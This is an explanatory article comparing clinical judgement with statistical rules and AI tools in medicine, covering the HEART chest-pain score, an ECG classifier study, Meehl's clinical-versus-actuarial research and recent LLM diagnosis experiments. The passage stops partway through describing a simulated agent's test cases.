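# Human judgement and empathy versus machine precision in clinical decisions: where AI should and should not replace physicians

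## What would it mean for a machine to replace a physician?

A physician works out what is wrong with a patient and what to do about it, mostly by clinical judgement, which means weighing evidence, experience and the patient's circumstances without a fixed formula. Artificial intelligence (AI) can make or inform some of the same decisions. AI programs read heart tracings and scans, estimate the chance of a heart attack and answer medical questions in ordinary language. Many of them are decision support, meaning that they inform or advise a clinician, who then decides. AI is autonomous when its output takes effect without a clinician reviewing the case first.

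Experts disagree about how far medicine should move from decision support to autonomous AI. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel et al., 2026) predicts that AI alone will outperform physicians at the cognitive tasks of medicine, even when the physicians use AI. The paper sets out to rebut *A Giant Leap*, a book by the physician Robert Wachter, who expects the best care to come from physicians aided by AI. Others think some parts of care should stay human however accurate the machines become. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, takes a version of this view in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026).

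The word "replace" is imprecise in this debate, because a physician does several jobs for every patient and a machine can take over one of them while the physician keeps doing the rest.

### One patient with chest pain

Suppose a 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department with pressure in his chest. A nurse first does triage, which means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Under-triage means rating an urgent case as less urgent than it is. Treating everybody as urgent wouldn't solve the problem either. *The impact of the HEART risk score in the early assessment*, the design paper for a Dutch trial, reports that about 20% of chest-pain patients have an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack, or the unstable angina that can precede one). The other 80% have something else, usually not life-threatening, and hospitals keep many of them for hours or days as a precaution.

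Then the physician takes over. She takes his history, asking when the pain began, whether it spreads to his arm or jaw, and what he was doing at the time. She examines him, listening to his heart and lungs and noticing that he is grey and sweating. From this she estimates his risk, which guides her choice of tests. He will have an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and a blood test for troponin, a protein that leaks out of damaged heart muscle. He may also need an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries with dye in them. She combines the results into a diagnosis and chooses a treatment. Somebody carries out the treatment, perhaps a cardiologist who threads a catheter into a blocked artery and opens it. Somebody explains to him what has happened and what his options are. Somebody also has to take responsibility if the hospital sends him home and he dies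 that night.

These nine tasks require quite different abilities. Emanuel and co-authors assign four of them to AI (questioning the patient, choosing tests, diagnosing and choosing treatment), along with the management of chronic disease. Their list does not include hands-on work with the patient. epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, notes in its summary of the article that physical procedures still keep clinicians involved.

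The later tasks also depend on the earlier ones. In *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* (2025), Takahashi, von Liechti and Tarshizi pointed out that the medical AI systems with near-perfect exam scores still needed someone to supply the relevant history and examination findings, and they thought it unclear whether the software could gather these itself. A program that diagnoses very well from a good summary has replaced the physician only at diagnosis, since whoever wrote the summary had already decided what to include.

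### The kinds of system

The oldest and simplest kind is the fixed rule or risk score, such as the HEART score for chest pain. According to *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk*, Six and colleagues designed it in 2006 so that staff could work it out without a calculator. It gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five items: history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin. Suppose our patient has a moderately suspicious history (1), non-specific changes on his ECG (1), an age between 45 and 65 (1), two risk factors (1) and a normal troponin (0). He scores 4. *Risk Scores for Patients with Chest Pain* summarises early studies in which patients scoring 4 to 6 had on average a 12% risk of a heart attack, a procedure to reopen or bypass an artery, or death within six weeks. The risk was 0.9% for patients scoring 0 to 3 and 65% for those scoring 7 to 10. With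 a normal ECG, our patient would have scored 3 and might well have gone home.

A group of physicians chose those points from experience and their reading of the literature, without statistical analysis, though *The HEART score in predicting major adverse cardiac events* notes that later regression analyses supported both the items and the weights. The first item also requires clinical judgement, since somebody has to decide whether a story is "moderately" or "highly" suspicious.

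An image classifier learns to sort pictures or tracings. Developers give it thousands of examples labelled with the right answer and adjust it until its outputs match. Queen of Hearts, a program from Powerful Medical, works this way on ECGs. Its developers used more than 18,000 ECGs, with angiography results as the right answers. The program doesn't use the patient's age, history or blood tests. It returns a number between 0 and 1 for each new ECG, and a number above 0.5 counts as a sign that a heart artery has suddenly blocked.

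A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that answers open questions in words. A reasoning model is an LLM trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. An LLM can attempt every task on the list that consists of words, from taking the history to explaining the diagnosis. This breadth makes it harder to test than an ECG classifier, which takes one kind of input and gives one kind of output. An LLM accepts whatever the user types and may answer differently the next time. Takahashi and colleagues add two weaknesses that matter for chest pain: LLMs can state falsehoods that clinicians find hard to spot, and they may rank a rare disease that fits the symptoms closely above a common one that fits them only partly.

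Agents are systems that plan and carry out a series of steps, often by using other software. Inside a hospital's electronic record, an agent could read the notes, order a troponin test, check the result, order a second test and page the cardiologist. A bad order from an agent sends a nurse to draw blood or give a drug, whereas a physician can ignore a bad paragraph from a chatbot. In an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acknowledges that agents may bring risks of their own, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists the abilities the agency proposes to test, including recognising when a tool has failed and stopping for a human before an irreversible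 step.

Robots are used to carry out treatment. The surgical robots in ordinary use relay a surgeon's hand movements to small instruments inside the patient, so the surgeon still makes the decisions. A robot that chose its own movements would be making some of those decisions itself, even if its hardware were similar.

### Four degrees of autonomy

Any of these systems can have more or less power to act. At the low end, a machine only informs. For example, a screen shows a score for the risk of a heart attack over the coming years, and the physician decides how to use it. Other machines recommend a particular action, which a person must then take. The British Heart Foundation's *Choosing a defibrillator* explains that a semi-automatic defibrillator analyses the heart rhythm and, if the casualty needs a shock, prompts the operator to press a button. Some machines act unless overruled. An automated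 insulin pump keeps adjusting the dose from a glucose sensor's readings until the wearer or a clinician steps in. Finally, a machine can act alone. A fully automatic defibrillator does the same work as the semi-automatic model, but it tells people to step back and then gives the shock without anyone pressing a button.

The FDA's discussion paper uses a similar ladder. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists its four levels as information that directs nobody, information that pushes towards an action (such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care), action under a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The FDA paper combines this ladder with a second scale, the harm a wrong output would cause. A machine that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat ranks lower on the combined scale than one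 that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, where a mistake can be far worse. None of this is policy yet, and the FDA describes the paper as a request for comments, not draft guidance.

The meaning of "autonomous" varies by context. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, the part of the US billing codes that classifies medical AI, applies the word to software that reaches a clinical interpretation without a physician's involvement, even if it then only makes a recommendation. At Level I, a physician must accept or reject the recommendation. Level II software must leave a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before it happens, for example through an alert. Level III software starts treatment itself and continues unless a physician intervenes. A Level I product is therefore autonomous for billing purposes but counts as decision support in the sense given above, because a physician decides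 whether to accept each recommendation.

### Measuring accuracy

There are several ways to measure how often such a machine would be right, and they can give very different impressions of the same program. Lindow, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction*, ran Queen of Hearts on the ECGs of 24,511 people who had come to five Swedish emergency departments with chest pain. Of these, 467 had a heart attack caused by a suddenly blocked artery.

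| | Blocked artery | No blocked artery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flagged the ECG | 243 | 237 | 480 |
| Program did not flag it | 224 | 23,807 | 24,031 |
| Total | 467 | 24,044 | 24,511 |

The program flagged 243 of the 467 people who had a blocked artery, a sensitivity of 52%. It cleared 23,807 of the 24,044 people who did not, a specificity of 99%. Of the 480 people it flagged, 243 had a blocked artery, a positive predictive value of 51%. In the same patients, the standard ECG criteria, which are based on a particular rise in one segment of the tracing, had a sensitivity of 23% and a positive predictive value of 17%. The program therefore found more than twice as many blocked arteries as the standard criteria, with fewer false alarms, but still missed nearly half.

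Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, hides almost all of this. When a condition is rare, even a useless test can have high accuracy. Queen of Hearts was right about 24,050 of the 24,511 patients, or 98.1%. A machine that never flagged anybody would have been right about 24,044, also 98.1%.

Lowering the program's cut-off raises its sensitivity but reduces its specificity. A cut-off of 0.05 instead of 0.5 would have caught 300 of the blocked arteries instead of 243, but raised the number of false alarms from 237 to 818. Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. Only 1.9% of the Swedish patients had a blocked artery. If one patient in five had one, a test with the same sensitivity and specificity as the program at the 0.5 cut-off would have a positive predictive value of about 93%.

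Sensitivity also varies from one group of patients to another. In *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Coronary Syndromes*, Marchetta, Granata and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier international test of the program on 2,222 patients, in which sensitivity was 80.6%. Lindow and colleagues suggest that it dropped to 52% because Swedish ambulance crews take patients with the most obvious ECGs straight to a heart unit, so the emergency departments see the harder ones.

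The Swedish study provides limited evidence about replacing physicians, for two reasons. The program outperformed standard criteria that a computer applied without a physician reading the tracings, so the study did not test it against a cardiologist. Three of the nine authors also hold shares in Powerful Medical, although the company had no part in deciding which patients had a blocked artery.

### From accuracy to benefit

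A test can be accurate without helping patients. Its output has to reach someone in time and change what that person does, and the change has to benefit the patient. Marchetta and colleagues insist on separate evidence for technical accuracy, clinical usefulness and patient benefit. In their review of AI along the whole heart-attack pathway, they find far more evidence of technical accuracy than of patient benefit.

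Much of the evidence on accuracy comes from conditions quite unlike a ward. In one study, 95 physicians read 18 difficult ECGs. Queen of Hearts classified 88.9% correctly, compared with about 65.6% for the physicians. But half of those ECGs came from patients with a blocked artery, and the physicians had no patient to question or examine. The Swedish study used ordinary patients, but it looked back at visits from 2017 and 2018, so nobody in the emergency department saw the program's output. Of the 243 patients the program correctly flagged, only 21 had an angiogram within 90 minutes of their ECG. There was plenty of room for faster treatment, but it is unknown whether an alert would have led to it.

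At one hospital, staff did get such an alert, from a system that combined symptoms, ECG and troponin. The median time from a patient's arrival to the opening of the artery fell from 69 minutes to 61. The study compared 57 patients from before the system was introduced with 32 from after, without randomisation, so other changes at the hospital could explain the difference.

A randomised trial called RAPIDxAI measured patient outcomes. The American College of Cardiology's *Re-engineering the Clinical Approach to Suspected Cardiac Chest Pain Assessment* (2024) reports that the trial enrolled 3,029 patients with raised troponin at twelve emergency departments in South Australia, some using an AI tool and others providing usual care. The tool estimated which kind of heart damage a patient had and suggested treatment, and it changed the care patients received. Among patients classified as having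 the classic kind of heart attack, caused by a problem in the artery itself, 81.8% received a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug) in the AI group, against 68.0% with usual care. Among those without that classification, 5.2% had an invasive angiogram in the AI group, against 9.4% with usual care.

Yet after six months, 26.0% of patients in the AI group had died of heart disease, had another heart attack or been unexpectedly readmitted to hospital with heart trouble, compared with 26.4% of the other patients. The confidence interval runs from a 14% reduction in the rate of these events to a 14% increase, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit or a modest harm. Sparing patients an invasive test with no rise in early deaths or heart attacks also has some value in itself. But physicians made the decisions in both groups, so the trial does not show how the algorithm would have performed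 without them.

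## Why do statistical rules often predict better than doctors?

Psychologists were comparing clinicians with formulas long before computers could read ECGs. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about whether a clinician or a formula is right more often when both use the same facts about a patient to predict the same thing, such as whether a treatment will work.

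A formula here means any fixed procedure that always gives the same answer for the same facts, whether it is a weighted sum that needs a computer or a tally of points like the HEART score. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) explains that Meehl limited his question to predictions with a short list of possible outcomes and thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended ones. Meehl also practised as a psychotherapist, and in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook* (1956) he wrote that observing his own mind at work had helped persuade him that clinicians have some unique abilities.

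### What the studies found

Meehl drew on about 20 studies. The earliest, by the sociologist Ernest Burgess in 1928, covered 3,000 offenders paroled in Illinois. Burgess counted how many of 21 factors were in each man's favour. Three prison psychiatrists did slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula did at least as well as the clinicians in all of Meehl's studies. Meehl had originally scored one for the clinicians, but it should have counted as a tie because its statistics contained an error.

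In a 1941 study, Wittman used a 30-item scale, drawn from social history and psychiatric examination, to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The hospital's psychiatrists made their own forecasts at a conference before treatment began. Among patients who went into remission, the scale was right for 90% and the psychiatrists for 52%. Among those who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. Across all 343 patients, accuracy was roughly 81% for the scale and 45% for the psychiatrists. Grove and Meehl suspect that the way staff judged outcomes made the psychiatrists look more accurate than they were.

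*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) provides the largest count. It is a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) of 136 studies of health and behaviour. In Grove and Meehl's early tally, the formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians were clearly more accurate in 8, and the other 64 were rough ties. A clear difference meant a gap about as large as that between 60% and 50% accuracy. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate, and they were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis.

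These studies covered medical diagnosis, prognosis and choice of treatment, as well as psychiatric diagnosis, parole, job training and bankruptcy. The human judges ranged from people with no relevant experience to medical subspecialists. Grove and Meehl hoped to find an area in which clinicians reliably did better, but found none. Medical doctors were not over-represented in the eight studies in which clinicians did better, and those studies had nothing else obvious in common. The amount of training or experience clinicians had made little difference to how well they did compared with the formula.

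Recht cites a later meta-analysis with a similar split. The statistical method did better on 52% of its 48 predictions, the clinicians did better on 10%, and there was no real difference on the other 38%.

These results suggest that formulas are rarely worse than clinicians, but nearly half the studies in the larger meta-analysis were ties, so it would be an overstatement to say that formulas beat clinicians. A tie is still a good result for the formula, because running it costs far less than an hour of a specialist's time.

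### Where the clinician loses accuracy

Psychologists use an equation called the lens model to work out why a clinician's predictions fall short. In its simplified form it is:

achievement = knowledge × predictability × consistency

Achievement is the correlation between the clinician's predictions and the actual outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Knowledge is how closely the clinician's weighting of the facts matches the best weighting. Predictability is how well the best weighted sum of those facts predicts the outcome. Consistency is how closely the clinician sticks to her own weighting from one patient to the next.

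A physician might have excellent knowledge (0.9) and fairly good consistency (0.7) when predicting a fairly predictable outcome (0.7). Her achievement would be 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.44. If she applied the same knowledge with perfect consistency, it would be 0.63. The whole gain would come from judging similar patients the same way.

The full equation adds a second term:

achievement = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

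G is knowledge, Re is predictability and Rs is consistency. C measures the clinician's useful insight that a weighted sum cannot express, for instance that two findings matter only when they occur together. C is important because Rs alone doesn't show whether a physician departed from her usual weighting because she was tired or careless, or because she spotted a subtle pattern. If the patterns she spots do predict the outcome, C will be well above zero.

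Goldberg's *Man versus Model of Man* (1970) compared 29 clinical psychologists with statistical models of their judgements. Each psychologist read 11 questionnaire scores for each of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic (an older label for less severe conditions such as anxiety). Goldberg then modelled each psychologist by finding the weighted sum of the scores that best reproduced their ratings, without using the patients' true diagnoses. Yet 25 of the 29 models predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they were based on. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

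The typical psychologist had a knowledge of 0.68, a predictability of 0.46 and a consistency of 0.77, which multiply to about 0.24. Insight beyond the weighted sum added roughly 0.05, for an achievement of 0.28. The typical model left out that insight but was perfectly consistent, and it reached 0.31. So inconsistency lowered the psychologists' achievement a little, but their larger problem was weighting the scores badly. A formula that just added three of the scores and subtracted two others reached 0.44, while the best of the 29 psychologists reached 0.39.

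Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings for each patient gave 0.35, better than the typical model, because the individual lapses partly cancelled out. A second opinion has some of the same benefit, though few hospitals could afford to have 29 clinicians assess each patient.

### How crude can a formula be?

Dawes (1979) showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that a good formula often doesn't need very precise weights for the facts it uses. For several earlier studies, he and a colleague built formulas with random weights, making sure only that each fact counted in the right direction. They also tried weighting every fact equally. The table shows the correlations with the true outcome.

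| What the judges predicted | Human judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best-fit weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (judges at Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (judges at Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

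Even the random formulas did better than the average human judge in all four rows. This is possible because different weightings tend to rank people in much the same order. If one formula counts the first of two unrelated facts double and another counts the second double, their results still correlate at 0.80.

Equal weights also beat the best-fit weights in three of the table's rows. Weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance patterns in it, and Dawes estimated that they need 15 or 20 cases per fact to beat equal weights. With the 861 psychiatric patients, the fitted weights clearly did better. The table helps explain how the HEART score can work even though its points were picked by hand. Its designers chose relevant items and got the direction of each one's effect right, which is most of what a rule needs to predict well.

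Dawes concluded that people, especially experts, are much better at choosing and recording information than at combining it. In his medical example, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, all of whom eventually died. The doctors recorded several features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did predict survival.

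Ordinary human weaknesses make doctors' predictions less accurate. Goldberg lists boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction, any of which can lead a clinician to judge the same case differently on two occasions. Clinicians also give too much weight to vivid facts. Dawes points out that one memorable patient who defied the odds can influence people more than a table summarising hundreds. Clinicians also rarely get reliable feedback on their predictions. An emergency physician who sends a patient home may never hear what became of him. If she admits a patient and treats him successfully, she may take his recovery as evidence that her prediction was right, when it was due to the treatment.

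Better feedback doesn't seem to fully close the gap between doctors and statistical rules, though. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, describe an experiment in which judges practised on the same kind of questionnaire results and saw the right answer immediately each time. After about 4,000 practice judgements, none had matched the simple formula.

### A contest scored by averages

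Recht thinks the formula's advantage follows "almost by definition" from the way researchers score the contest. Imagine 100 chest-pain patients whose recorded facts are identical, 20 of whom are having a heart attack. A rule that predicts "no heart attack" for all of them will be right 80 times. If a physician predicts heart attacks in 20 of the patients using only those facts, on average she will be right about 4 of the 20 she picks and 64 of the 80 she doesn't, or 68 in all. She can beat the rule only if more than half of her picks are right, and for that she needs to know something that isn't in the record.

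No hospital would want to use that rule, because missing a heart attack is much worse than ordering an unnecessary test. But even after accounting for that difference, the physician gains nothing by treating some of the 100 patients differently, because if a 20% risk justifies testing one of them, it justifies testing them all.

This shows that the best possible rule can't lose, but not that any particular rule is good, since people have to build real rules from limited data about the past. So the studies were still needed, and they suggest that fairly crude rules are usually good enough. Recht's argument also implies that a clinician might still win if she knows something that isn't in the data, if the patients have changed since the rule was built, or if the score measures the wrong thing.

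### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection. In his example, a formula gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday. Anybody who knows that he has a broken leg this Friday will put the chance near zero, but the formula still gives 90% because it doesn't account for broken legs.

Medicine has many cases like the broken leg, where a fact the rule leaves out should override its prediction. Suppose the man with chest pain says it tears through to his back, and his pulse is much weaker in one arm than in the other. This suggests a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery, which can kill him within hours. The HEART score doesn't include a comparison of pulses, so a physician who followed it and ignored her own examination would be making a serious mistake.

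So clinicians sometimes know better than the formula, but they may not be able to tell when. Meehl argued that once the clinician has made a definite guess, "we can check up on him actuarially", by counting how often such guesses turn out right.

In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had all the facts that went into the formula and more, and in none did they have fewer. They could use the extra facts to spot exceptions that the formula missed, yet they clearly predicted better in only eight studies. In a 1943 study, college counsellors and a formula both predicted new students' grades. The formula used a test score and school marks. The counsellors had both of these, along with personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. They did about as well as the formula for women and worse for men.

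A more direct test is to show clinicians the formula's answer and let them overrule it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe a study that did this with clinicians who used intelligence tests to diagnose progressive brain dysfunction. The formula classified 83% of new cases correctly. Experienced clinicians classified 58% correctly on their own and 75% when they could see the formula's answer. For inexperienced clinicians, the figures were 63% and 68%. The formula helped both groups, but both would have done better to follow it every time. Dawes, Faust and Meehl conclude that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions to it, so they reject more correct answers than incorrect ones.

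Part of the reason is that few facts justify overruling a formula as clearly as a broken leg does, but many feel as if they do. Overruling a 90% prediction improves accuracy only if the new fact brings the chance below 50%. A broken leg easily does that, but hearing that Professor Glotz looked tired at lunch probably doesn't. People are also quick to give up on a formula once they have seen it fail, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula because it made "obvious errors", even though no one had found a clinician who made fewer.

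Some people reply that clinicians should use both methods, but Grove and Meehl think this evades the problem, because one has to prevail whenever the formula and the clinician disagree. A reasonable compromise is to let clinicians overrule the formula only for reasons they state in advance or write down, and then to check the results. It would also make sense to let them overrule it more freely when they are being more cautious than the formula. If a physician wrongly suspects a torn aorta, her patient has an unnecessary scan, but if she wrongly sends him home, he may die. A simple count of right and wrong answers, like the one in the brain study, gives these two errors equal weight.

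### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

A related objection is that experienced clinicians have tacit knowledge, meaning they can recognise things they can't put into words. A nurse may feel that a patient "looks wrong" without being able to say why. The psychologists in Goldberg's study couldn't use this kind of knowledge because they saw only 11 numbers and never met the patients. The study is therefore good evidence about how people combine numbers, but not about what they might notice at a bedside.

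But a formula can include tacit knowledge. Many of Wittman's 30 items were vague impressions that psychiatrists formed during their normal work, and the scale still combined them better than the psychiatrists did. The history item in the HEART score works similarly. A hospital could ask nurses to rate their worry about each patient from 0 to 2 and test whether the ratings predict anything. If they do, the formula can include them, and nurses will still be needed to provide them. Recht adds that computers can use a growing range of facts now that language models can process clinical notes.

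The objection from tacit knowledge still holds when no one thought to ask for the information. A formula can't use a smell on the patient's breath or a frightened glance at a husband if no one recorded it. Tacit knowledge is therefore quite a strong reason to keep people gathering information, but a much weaker reason to let them combine it in their heads.

### When the patients or the outcomes are wrong

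Any rule built from past cases relies on future cases being similar. This caused a problem in the Swedish emergency departments, where Queen of Hearts' sensitivity dropped. Clinicians' accuracy also varies from place to place. In Goldberg's samples from seven hospitals and clinics, the typical psychologist's correlation with the true diagnosis ranged from 0.15 to 0.43, while the simple five-score formula's ranged from 0.27 to 0.56. The formula did better than the typical psychologist in six of the seven samples.

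That result concerns moving a formula between hospitals in one period, but medicine also changes over time. New treatments alter which patients survive, and a new disease has no recorded outcomes. In these situations, a clinician who reasons from how the body works can make a sensible guess even when there is no relevant data for a formula. Someone also has to keep checking the formula against recent patients, because its output looks the same after it has stopped being accurate.

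Critics also complained that the outcomes in the studies were trivial, and Dawes admitted that many of them, such as first-year grades, were "short-term and unprofound". He replied that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, and that there was no reason to expect clinicians to predict it better than formulas. The critics had had 25 years to produce an example of clinicians doing better, and had failed.

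This seems a fair answer to who predicts better, but it doesn't address the danger of predicting the wrong thing. Goldberg's "true" diagnoses were themselves judgements by other clinicians who had more information, so a formula fitted to them would also reproduce any mistakes those clinicians shared. Or suppose a hospital builds a rule to predict which patients will be readmitted within a month. A patient who dies at home is not readmitted, so he would be counted as a success. More data of the same kind would only improve the predictions of readmission. A physician is likely to notice the error at once because she knows what the number was supposed to measure.

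### Deciding what to predict

The case for formulas is strongest when clinicians make the same prediction repeatedly, there are few possible outcomes, and someone records what happens. One example is predicting whether a patient with chest pain will have a heart attack within six weeks. Much of a physician's work is different. Before anyone can calculate a risk, for example, someone has to realise that a patient's complaint about his new shoes might be a sign of swollen feet and heart failure. Dawes, one of the strongest advocates of formulas, wrote that they cannot replace the expert in deciding "what to look for".

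People must decide what a statistical rule should aim for before it can be useful. Dawes illustrates this with a dispute in Denver in the 1970s over which bullets the police should use. Ballistics experts and politicians had been arguing for particular bullets, confusing what the bullets did with what they ought to do. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, separated these questions by asking the policymakers which effects mattered and having the experts rate each bullet on those effects alone. An equal-weight sum of the ratings identified a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker than the standard one and less likely to cause serious injury, and the city adopted it.

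Medical formulas also contain choices about how much each outcome matters, often without the patient knowing. The early studies of the HEART score, for instance, gave a procedure on an artery the same weight as a death. That is convenient for research, but a patient might accept a higher chance of a procedure to lower his chance of dying. How he weighs the two depends on his values, which his physician can't learn from records of other people's chest pain.

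## Can AI diagnose hard cases better than physicians?

Diagnosis is often the kind of open-ended problem that Meehl left to clinicians. A patient with a fever and a rash might have any of several hundred diseases, and the physician has to think of the right one before judging how likely it is. Physicians call their list of candidates a differential diagnosis. LLMs can also write these lists and suggest tests and treatments.

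In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues ran six experiments on OpenAI's o1 series, reasoning models that came out in late 2024. Five tested a preview version, o1-preview, on written cases. The sixth tested the finished model, o1, on emergency department records.

### Five experiments on written cases

The *New England Journal of Medicine* regularly publishes difficult real cases with their solutions, and researchers have tested diagnostic software on the series since the 1950s. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview 143 of these cases, and two physicians compared its lists of possible diagnoses with the journal's answers. The correct diagnosis was on the list in 78.3% of cases (95% confidence interval 70.7% to 84.8%) and at the top in 52%. On 101 of the cases, o1-preview did better than physicians who had attempted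 them in an earlier study. It also chose the right next test in 87.5% of the 136 cases where the graders could judge this.

Another experiment used 20 teaching cases, each in four stages. Graders marked how well each answer explained its reasoning. The model got full marks on 78 of 80 answers. Attending physicians (fully qualified seniors) did so on 28 of 80, and residents, who are still training, on 16 of 72. But the model was not significantly better than either group at listing the diagnoses that would be most dangerous to miss.

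Brodeur and colleagues tested the model on five vignettes (written patient cases used to test clinicians or machines) about what to do next, for example how to investigate unexplained weight loss. The marking scheme was one that earlier researchers had developed with 25 experts. The model's median score was 89%. Physicians had scored 34% with their usual reference works and 41% with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Brodeur and colleagues estimate that the model outscored the physicians without GPT-4 by 48 percentage points (confidence interval 38 to 59).

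The results were less clear on six diagnostic vignettes that had never been made public. The model's median score was 97% and the physicians' was 74%, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from slightly below zero to 41 points, so the difference could be due to chance. In the remaining experiment, the model estimated the probability of disease before and after a test in five primary care cases. It did about as well as GPT-4, and both models' estimates varied much less than those of the 553 clinicians who had answered the same questions.

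In all five experiments, the physicians' scores came from earlier studies of the same cases. The graders marked only the model's new answers, so they must have known that a machine had written them.

### Seventy-six emergency patients

The sixth experiment compared o1 with physicians directly and hid the source of each answer. It used the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Two attending physicians in internal medicine, o1, and the older GPT-4o each wrote a differential diagnosis for every patient at three stages. The triage records contained little more than the patient's age, sex, main complaint, vital signs and a nurse's note. The second stage added the emergency physician's notes and test results, and the third added the notes that doctors wrote when they admitted the patient to a ward or intensive care.

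*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes how the team disguised the answers. Software reduced each answer to a ranked list of at most five disease names and spelled out the abbreviations. An emergency physician checked 100 of these lists against the originals and found one error. Two other attending physicians, both co-authors, then scored the lists and tried to guess who had written each one. In the final version of the study, one chose "can't tell" for about 84% of the lists and the other for about 94%.

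An answer counted as a success if the list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The differences were statistically significant at the first two stages but not at admission, where o1 succeeded with 62 patients and Physician 1 with 60. Because the sample is small, o1's 67.1% is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points in either direction. The marking was also somewhat subjective. The two graders gave the same score to only 54% of the lists before they discussed their disagreements. They had also decided each patient's true diagnosis themselves, by reading the whole record.

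Two physicians are also too few to represent the profession. At admission, Physician 1 outscored Physician 2 by more than o1 outscored Physician 1. Both physicians were internists, not specialists in emergency medicine, and the study did not score the doctors who had treated these patients.

Some accounts of the study went further than the paper or got details wrong. A press release said the model had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions". Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, objected in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that o1 had only given second opinions on diagnosis and had managed no patients. Smithsonian magazine reported that the preview model had read the hospital records, but the finished o1 had done so. A critic, allenlimd, wrote in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*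 that o1 put the correct diagnosis at the top of its list 67.1% of the time at triage, but that figure includes every case in which the correct diagnosis was anywhere among the five listed. The researchers became more careful over time. Their 2024 version called the model's performance "superhuman", but the title and abstract of the *Science* paper don't use the word.

### An agent that orders its own tests

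Clinicians had already gathered the information in Brodeur and colleagues' experiments, but MIRA, an agent from Dresden and Heidelberg, has to ask for it. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (*Nature*, 2026), Kather and colleagues put MIRA inside a closed copy of an electronic health record, where its orders could not reach a real patient. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview and has eleven tools with more than 85,000 possible actions in total, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*.

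A consultation begins with a text chat in which a second LLM plays the patient, answering from the history recorded by the real patient's doctors. MIRA then makes a plan and requests a physical examination, and the software returns the findings in the record. MIRA revises its plan and orders blood tests, cultures or scans. For one patient with a cough, fever and breathlessness, MIRA requested a chest scan and gave suspected pneumonia as the reason. The software returns the earliest result on file, so that it reflects the patient's condition before treatment. If the hospital never did the test, the software reports only that the result is unavailable. Finally, MIRA names a diagnosis, prescribes drugs with doses, requests any procedures and admits the patient.

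The 574 cases came from a public database of real hospital records. They covered eight conditions:

- appendicitis (148 cases)
- cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder (129)
- pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs (90)
- diverticulitis, an inflammation of pouches in the bowel (54)
- pancreatitis (52)
- urinary tract infection (49)
- pneumonia (29)
- pancreatic cancer (23)

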